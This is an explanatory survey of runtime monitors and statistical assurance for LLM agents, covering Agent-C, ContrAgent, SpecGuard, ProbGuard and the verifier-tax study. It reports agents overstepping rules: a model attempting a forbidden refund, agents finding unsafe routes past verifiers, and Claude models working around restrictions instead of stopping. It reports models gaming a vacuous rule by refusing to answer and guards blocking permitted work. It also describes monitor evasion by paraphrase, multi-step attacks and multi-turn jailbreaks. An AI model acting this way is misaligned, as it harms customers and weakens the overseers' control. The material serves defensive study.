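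A refusal is more useful when it includes what the agent should do instead. For example, ContrAgent might reject a refund with a message that the agent must check the policy first. In a simulation of 400 evacuations, Kekatos and colleagues gave a simple planner the reason for each refusal. The planner then found a permitted way to deliver the record in 80.5% of the 308 runs with a refusal. Violations fell from 77% of runs to none. Deliveries also fell, from 100% to 85%, because some runs had no permitted destination within reach.

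### Correcting a call while the model writes it

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, intervenes before the model has finished proposing a call. One of its rules for an online shop is that the agent must identify a customer before it looks up an order. The formula for this rule requires that the agent has already searched for the customer by e-mail address, that the search returned something other than "user not found", and that the order belongs to that customer. Without the last requirement, anyone who identified themselves could see other people's orders.

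While the model writes a tool call, Agent-C repeats these steps:

1. It reads the unfinished text as a proposed call.
2. It looks up any facts that the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. An SMT solver checks whether the trace would still satisfy the rules with this call added.
4. If not, Agent-C has the model write that part again and makes the rejected text less likely.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can redo a single argument of a call. The companies behind closed models don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so with those models Agent-C has to request a whole new call.

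The lookups in step 2 let Agent-C enforce rules that cannot be checked from a log of calls alone. The shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, tried to make the refund even though its prompt contained the rule. Agent-C compared the request with the recorded payment method, and the agent refused the refund.

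The results for two closed models from 2025 were:

| | Runs that follow the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 83.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 70.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 75.2% |

The second column gives the safe success rate, so the increase shows that Agent-C turned some violations or failures into safe successes, but not that the agents completed more tasks overall.

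### One set of rules for several uses

ContrAgent divides each rule into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. In the running example, the assumption might be that every answer from the consent database carries today's date, and the guarantee might be that the agent leaks nothing. If the company wrote the rule as a single implication, an outdated answer would make the assumption false, and the rule would hold even if the agent leaked data. ContrAgent instead reports that the assumption failed, and can withhold the outdated answer from the agent.

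Xiao and colleagues tested it on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven fields, with an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks refused | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

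With a smaller Gemini model, the refusal rate using the prompt fell from 94% to 45%, while the rate using ContrAgent stayed at 98%. This is strong evidence for checking such procedures outside the model. But SOPBench supplies each procedure as a structured graph of constraints, so the test provides little evidence about policies written only as ordinary text.

AgentLTL uses its rules to block calls during a run and to score the run, and it can also use the score as a reward in training. Suppose the company gives weight 3 to identifying the customer before a lookup, 2 to looking up an order before refunding it, and 1 to eventually confirming the refund. A run that breaks only the third rule scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The system can block calls that would break either of the first two rules, but it can't tell whether a run has broken the third until the run ends.

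*AgentLTL* reports such training for a small model, Qwen3-4B. On two kinds of procedure left out of the training, compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and correct answers from 8% to 46%. But only half of the reward came from the rules, and the rest from correct answers and similarity to a model solution, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed to these gains.

Training also makes vacuous rules more dangerous, because a model may learn to exploit them. One AgentLTL rule requires every name or number in an answer to appear in the result of some tool call, so an answer with no names or numbers satisfies it. When the researchers told models to answer only from retrieved evidence, the two larger models improved on this rule mostly by refusing to answer. That experiment involved no training, but a reward based on the rule alone would also favour refusals.

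### Violations spread over several steps

A monitor can detect some violations only by combining different kinds of information. In an example from Kekatos and colleagues, an agent gets a protective medical marking for an aircraft and plans a route across the front line. It then changes the cargo list. The field for the type of load still contains "cargo", but the accompanying text mentions ammunition. Each step is permissible on its own, but the aircraft must not cross the line under a medical marking with ammunition on board.

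Their system uses one monitor for places, one for the order and timing of events, and one for the content of texts. On nine attacks that the researchers designed, the results were:

| Monitors in use | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 78% |
| Place and time | 56% |
| Time and content | 44% |
| Place and content | 33% |
| All three | 0% |

Checking each call on its own let 67% of the attacks through and refused a third of the legitimate runs. In the result for all three monitors, a suspicion from the content monitor counts as a violation. If such suspicions go to a person instead, the system blocks eight of the nine attacks itself.

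The content monitor is a fixed list of words and phrases, so an attacker can defeat it with a paraphrase. The nine attacks also suit the rules, because the same people wrote both. A better test, using 400 generated variations, revealed that the monitor was refusing every one of 33 legitimate data channels, because two parts of the program looked up the same permission under different names. After the researchers fixed this, the system made no errors on the variations.

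Conversations can hide a violation in the same way. SpecGuard, from Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, checks for attempts to get harmful help from a chatbot over several turns. It uses 15 predicates, such as "the user states a harmful aim" and "the reply gives procedural detail", and ten formulas that describe forbidden patterns. One of them is, in simplified form,

◇(HarmfulAim ∧ ○(Continue ∧ Help))

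SpecGuard checks a formula that describes a forbidden pattern, in which a user states a harmful aim and, in the next turn, asks the chatbot to continue and gets substantive help. It raises an alarm when the formula becomes true. It needs to store only whether the previous turn contained a harmful aim. The chatbot's reply stays in a buffer until the check is complete.

| Benchmark | Harmful conversations detected | False alarms | Most detected by any of four guard models |
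|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 62.7% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 48.8% |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% |

The guard models judged each turn separately, which put them at a disadvantage. On the English benchmark, the six formulas that connect neighbouring turns added 172 correct alarms and 14 false ones. But the four single-turn formulas alone did much better than the guard models, so most of SpecGuard's advantage probably comes from how it extracts facts from the text and combines them.

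SpecGuard reads the text with fixed matching rules. Li and colleagues prove that the monitor evaluates its formulas correctly, but the proof takes the predicates' values as given, so it does not cover mistakes in reading the text. They acknowledge that attackers could study the published rules to evade them. If the English false-alarm rate applied to ordinary customers, SpecGuard would interrupt about one harmless conversation in nine.

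### Predicting a violation

The monitors described so far react when the agent proposes a forbidden action. ProbGuard intervenes earlier, when a violation has become likely. It uses the Markov chain it learned from recorded runs to calculate the probability that the rest of the run will be safe, given the current state.

Suppose the customer-service agent's logs give these estimates:

| Current state | Next state | Probability of a safe run |
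|---|---|---|
| Request received | record read 50%, safe end 50% | 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 = 0.97 |
| Record read | risky draft 20%, safe end 80% | 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 = 0.94 |
| Risky draft | leak 30%, safe end 70% | 0.70 |

The company has to choose a threshold below which the monitor intervenes. In 1,000 runs, it could expect:

| Threshold | The monitor intervenes when | Interventions | Runs that would have leaked | False alarms |
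|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | the agent has written a risky draft | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.95 | the agent has read a record | 500 | 30 | 470 |

The higher threshold gives an earlier warning, but it interrupts 400 more harmless runs for the same 30 leaks. The company gains little from an earlier warning about a message that can wait in an outbox. A car needs time to brake, so an earlier warning can justify more false alarms. In driving simulations, ProbGuard predicted violations up to 16 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms, and up to 39 seconds ahead at stricter ones.

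The results also depend on how the system responds to a predicted violation. With simulated household robots, having the model plan again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Stopping the robot under a stricter setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished. A company could use such predictions to prompt the agent early and still rely on an exact monitor to block a forbidden call.

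### What a reported 100% means

A report of 100% compliance means that the check found no violation of the written conditions in the events it observed. As with Soteria, a perfect score for Agent-C against the rules it enforces mainly confirms that the program works.

How well a system prevents violations can depend heavily on the rules it enforces. AgentSpec prevented every traffic violation in its driving tests when it used rules that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand, but it prevented them in only five of eight scenarios when it used rules written by OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model. A program that checked only for compliance with o1's rules could still have reported 100% compliance.

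Rules can also be missing because the monitor lacks the information to check them. For one customer-service benchmark, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that a program can check from the names, arguments and order of tool calls. They left out the rules that depend on facts in the customer database, so an agent could satisfy all 37 and still give a refund to someone not entitled to one.

Kekatos and colleagues had a small language model plan evacuations while an attacker tried to mislead it. The model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without a monitor and in none of 12 with one. Because there were so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate with the monitor still extends to 24%.

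## Judging whether a system that passes its checks is safe

Suppose a software supplier tells a company, "This agent satisfies its safety conditions." The supplier may have proved a property of every run of a workflow model, run a monitor for a month without an alarm, or tried twelve test requests. Before giving the agent access to customer records, the company needs to know which of these the supplier did.

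### What the claim must state

The claim needs at least six parts. For the customer-service agent, they could be:

| Part | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | The running condition, with the exception for messages to the customer | Nobody knows whether sending Ann her own number counts as a violation. |
| How each predicate is decided | A program reads Read(c) from the log; a language model judges Contains(m,f) and missed 5% of leaks in a test | A paraphrased address may count as compliant. |
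| Events observed | All tool calls, but not replies in the chat window | The agent may leak through a channel that the log omits. |
| Model or environment assumed | The consent database is up to date, and the agent cannot edit it | An outdated entry makes a leak look permitted. |
| Method | A proof about the workflow, and 3,000 test runs | A reader may mistake a test for a proof. |
| Who may revise the rule | The data protection officer, who can also suspend the agent | A known fault stays in the rule. |

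Amer and colleagues ask for most of the same information. They also want whoever makes the claim to separate proven results from measurements and mere expectations. The last row of the table is easy to fill in badly. A staff member who clicks "approve" on every message cannot correct a faulty rule without the information, time and authority to question it.

The claim should also identify the exact version of the agent. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a machine-readable record with six fields: the property, a description, the metric, its value, the evidence and the context. The evidence includes a cryptographic hash of the tested file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the supplier replaces the model, the code no longer matches, so a program could block the agent's release until someone repeats the tests. The record makes it harder to reuse old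 results, but it would not reveal that the definition of consent ignores withdrawals.

### The safe success rate

Even a well-documented claim of compliance leaves open whether the agent does its job. The safe success rate covers both. For n runs, let Tᵢ be 1 if run i completes its task correctly and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the run contains a violation and 0 otherwise. Then

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Tᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

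If the agent completes 80 of 100 requests but leaks something in 15 of those 80 runs, its safe success rate is 65%. The 15 runs with leaks are unsafe successes, which an ordinary success rate would include. An agent that refuses every request has a safe success rate of zero.

The rate treats every other outcome alike. Of two agents that score 65%, one might leak data in the remaining 35% of runs while the other apologises and passes the customer to a colleague. The company therefore also needs to know the share of all runs that contain a violation.

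### The verifier-tax study

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the safe success rate of two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. In the simplest version, the model called tools directly. In another, the same model also acted as planner and verifier. The verifier had the policy's rules in its prompt and could reject a call and ask for a better one. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went through anyway. A separate program then searched the logs for violations.

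| | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

With GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the non-compliant calls. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Almost all of GPT-OSS-20B's successes were unsafe, with or without the verifier.

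Adding a verifier did not lower the safe success rate (SSR) in any of the table's four rows, and the rate was already close to zero without one. The table therefore does not support the claim that blocking stops agents from finishing their work safely, which Dantas and colleagues list among the field's main claims as "Enforcement reduces SSR". The study does show that adding a verifier requires more computation, as the versions with one processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text per task.

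The 94.1% interception rate also means little if the verifier did not check for the most common violation. A breakdown by Sah and colleagues lists one kind of violation in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. If those violations were the 6% of non-compliant calls that got past the verifier, it would have had to reject about 10,000 others, but it rejected only about 2,500 calls in the whole study. The verifier and the audit must therefore have used different definitions of a violation. The verifier was prompted to approve one whole class of calls, some of which the audit could count as violations.

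The rule that lets a call through after three rejections had almost no effect. Only 28 runs reached that point, and when Sah and colleagues counted them all as failures, the success rate changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Longer conversations also helped little in a separate test on the retail tasks, where success stopped improving after 30 turns and the safe success rate stayed near zero.

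### Why Agent-C did better

Agent-C, which checks each call with a solver, raised the safe success rates of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by three to five percentage points. The verifier-tax study used the same airline and retail tasks, so the choice of tasks cannot explain why its results differ. The measures are also nearly the same, since both studies count only tasks completed without a violation, though they define violations differently.

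Agent-C has the model substitute a permitted call, but the verifier also asked for a revised one, so this alone does not explain their different results. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports retail-task results for Qwen3-8B, a model about as small as GLM-4-9B. Its safe success rate was 11.3% without any guard, 36.5% when Agent-C rejected whole calls and prompted the model again, and 42.1% when Agent-C corrected calls as the model wrote them. Correcting a call midway therefore accounts for only a small part of the gain.

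The same paper tested two other guards that block calls, DynaGuard and AgentSpec. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the safe success rates were:

| | How it checks | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | – | 25.5% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | a language model's judgement | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | fixed rules | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | a solver | 53.3% | 35.8% |

On the retail tasks, DynaGuard cut the rate by more than half, which is better evidence of a verifier tax than anything in the study that coined the term. AgentSpec also blocks calls, but it raised the rate in both domains and did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks. The accuracy of the check therefore seems to matter more than whether the system blocks calls or replaces them. The comparison somewhat favours the two rule-based guards, because the researchers wrote the rules by hand for these policies. The studies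 also used different models to simulate the customers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Agent-C tests and a much smaller model in the verifier-tax study.

Newer agents do far better than those in the verifier-tax study, though on different tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) introduces SafeActBench, a benchmark in which a program checks that an agent has established every requirement before each consequential action. The best of ten configurations, a Claude 5 model in Anthropic's Claude Code, handled 67.2% of cases entirely correctly. It scored between 60% and 66% on the four parts that assess both the final decision and the steps leading to it, but 97.7% on the part that assesses only the decision, so an evaluation of decisions alone would have made it look almost faultless.

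### How strong the published evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine principal claims from their 38 studies, using GRADE, a system from medicine. Each claim starts at High and drops one level for each of four problems:

- limitations of the studies, such as testing only one family of models
- conflicting results
- a test setting too unlike real use
- too little data, such as a single study

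Seven of the nine claims are rated Very Low, the bottom level, and two are rated Moderate. Very Low means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one, not that the claim is false. The verifier-tax claim was downgraded three levels because it rests on one study of one benchmark, with no confidence interval for the main figures. The claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains is also rated Very Low.

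Even these grades may be too high. GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low, and Dantas and colleagues advise readers who prefer that stricter standard to lower every rating by one level. They also did not assess publication bias, which matters in this field because researchers are unlikely to publish a paper about a guard that fails.

The review is frank about weaknesses in its own selection of studies. One person did the original screening and did not keep the individual records. In September 2026, three of the authors repeated the search and screened the 37 records it returned. They agreed well with each other, unanimously on 32, but the exercise exposed several problems:

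- The repeated search found only 13 of the 38 studies in the review.
- All three screeners judged three of those 13 to be outside the review's scope, including the person who had originally included them.
- They found 11 relevant papers that the review lacks, ten of which were available before the original search. One is SHIELDAGENT.
- Nobody repeated the later stages, in which the reviewer read the full papers and extracted the data.

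The review gives only two Moderate ratings. One is for its finding on how often language models write well-formed temporal formulas, but the screeners rejected three of the four supporting studies as out of scope. The review is therefore useful to a company as an overview of the field, but the company should not base its plans on any single percentage in it.

### What testing can support

If nobody can prove that the agent satisfies its condition, the company can still test it. Suppose it runs the agent 3,000 times and finds no violation. If the true probability of a violation is p per run, and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the test leaves plausible:

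(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%

If a system completes 3,000 test runs without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, a test with no violations would happen less than one time in 20. For n runs without a violation, the bound is about 3/n. One violation in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on how often the company uses the agent. At a million runs a year, a 0.1% bound would allow up to 1,000 leaks. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million runs without a leak.

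Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a violation and the steps are independent, the chance of a run without any violation is 0.999 raised to the number of steps:

| Steps | Chance of no violation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |

The share of runs without a violation depends heavily on whether violations at different steps are independent. At a rate of 0.1% per step, 99.9% of 1,000-step runs could be clean if all the violations fall in the same few runs, but none are if every run contains exactly one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies bounds on whether an agent completes a multi-step task, warns that such bounds depend on assumptions that audits do not test. Testing whole runs of realistic length is safer, because the bound then applies to the run directly.

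#### Conditions for a valid test

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out what a statistical test requires. Testers must draw cases at random from the situations the system will meet in use, reproduce its real environment, and correctly recognise each failure. The future must also resemble the past, so short tests with an empty memory are not enough for an agent whose memory fills up over months.

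The requirement to recognise failures is particularly hard for predicates such as Contains to meet. If the detector misses half of all leaks at random, a clean test of 3,000 runs supports an upper bound on the leak rate no tighter than 0.2%. If the detector never recognises a paraphrase, the test provides no bound on leaks by paraphrase.

Running 50 tasks 60 times each also produces 3,000 runs, but these provide little evidence about a 51st task. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. Some counted repeated attempts at one task, and others counted a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, so the numbers could not be treated as counts from independent trials. The paper also points out that a reported 0% may not mean there were no violations. Fourteen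 violations in 3,000 runs round to 0% when reported as a whole percentage.

The decision to stop testing can distort the result too. A company that keeps testing until it gets 3,000 clean runs in a row will eventually get them, even if the true failure rate is well above 0.1%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem. It calculates an upper bound on the probability of a failure not yet seen, and updates the bound as results arrive. With high probability, the true value never exceeds the bound during the test, so testers can check the results as often as they like and stop once the bound is low enough.

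#### Attackers and new kinds of request

Both the 0.1% and the 37% hold only if the agent faces the same mix of situations as in the test. An attacker changes the mix on purpose. Suppose one request in 100,000 has a wording that makes the agent leak. A test of 3,000 ordinary requests has a 97% chance of missing that wording, but an attacker who discovers it can use it every time. More ordinary tests would hardly help, so the company would need people or programs that search for such wordings. Even then, a failed search would show only that those searchers had found nothing.

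The mix of requests can also change without an attacker. Suppose business customers sent 1% of the requests in the test. An overall leak rate of 0.1% could then mean that 10% of their requests caused a leak and no others did. If business customers later sent half of all requests, the overall rate would rise to 5%, even though the agent is unchanged.

An agent may itself search for ways around a restriction. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when Claude models took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, they had mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A test without such a restriction would give little idea of how an agent behaves when it meets one.

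### The harm of blocking permitted outputs

A company worried about these uncertainties might make its guard stricter, but Amer and colleagues argue that blocking an output can also do harm, which people too easily overlook. If the agent drafts a message warning a repair firm that a batch of heaters can catch fire, and the detector mistakes the batch number for a phone number, blocking the message could do more damage than most leaks. They add that a guard may block the message that would have revealed a fault in the rule, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the rule is sound. They present both problems as possibilities and have no data on how often either occurs.

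The harm can be measured, at least partly. The detector in the earlier example stopped 190 leaks and wrongly blocked 196 permitted messages, so it is worth using if an average leak does slightly more harm than an average wrong block. If only 2 of the 10,000 messages were violations, the same detector would still block about 200 permitted messages but stop only about two leaks. A leak would then have to be roughly 100 times as harmful as a wrong block to justify using it. A detector worth using on messages to strangers may therefore not be worth using on routine notes to a courier, if those rarely contain violations.

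Benchmarks may understate how much safety rules reduce a system's usefulness. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) reports that adding a set of safety rules to the prompts of three models reduced their scores on harmless tasks by only 5% on average. But the test used tasks with a single correct action, so it left out borderline requests, where wrong refusals are presumably most common.

### An argument that combines the evidence

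Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testing alone cannot justify confidence in critical systems. For aircraft, the target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and testing for that long would take around 115,000 years. Engineers instead write an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports small claims and the small claims together support a large one. For the customer-service agent, part of it might be:

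| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Every message to an outsider goes through the filter. | Model checking of the workflow, and a monitor that blocks any other route | A new tool that sends text outside the company |
| The filter removes exact copies of fields. | A proof about its code | A phone number written in an unexpected format |
| The filter catches most paraphrases. | Tests on random drafts, and separate attacks by specialists | A change of model, or a new kind of attack |
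| The consent list is correct. | Regular comparison with recorded calls | A telephone call that nobody logs |
| Staff find and correct the leaks that remain. | Audits of sent messages, and customers' complaints | Reviewers without the time to read them |

Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. The proof about the workflow holds whatever an attacker writes, if the model of the workflow is right, but it does not cover paraphrases. Tests measure how well the filter handles paraphrases, but only for the cases they sample. Monitoring can show that customers or attackers have changed their behaviour, though perhaps only after a leak.

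Multiplying the numbers in such an argument gives the correct leak rate only if the filter's miss rate comes from drafts that this agent writes. For example, if 1% of drafts contain a paraphrased field and the filter misses 10% of those, then 0.1% of messages leak. When one language model both writes and checks the messages, as in the verifier-tax study, a phrase that it fails to recognise as private while writing is likely to be missed again while checking.

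Zhao's system for combining safety records automatically has a similar problem. In one example, two image classifiers with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, and a rule described as conservative gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. But if the pair is right only when both classifiers are, and the 20% of images that one gets wrong don't overlap with the 40% that the other gets wrong, the pair is right on only 40% of images.

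Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can yet understand an AI component well enough to certify it directly, and they call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI speculative. They recommend trusting the component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers can analyse. This suits the customer-service agent, where ordinary software can control how messages leave. It helps less with paraphrases, because a guard that recognises them probably has to be a language model as well. They also warn that serious accidents often happen when components that each work correctly interact unexpectedly, so the safety argument must cover the company's staff and databases as well as the agent.

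Analysing a system beforehand can make a test stronger evidence of safety. By one calculation, if engineers are already 95% confident that a system contains no faults, a period without failures supports a prediction about ten times as long. A company can use this to introduce a system gradually, extending its use as the record of operation without failures grows. It could start the customer-service agent with a few hundred customers and no medical notes. The first customers bear more risk than later ones, and the calculation fails if the engineers' initial confidence was unfounded.
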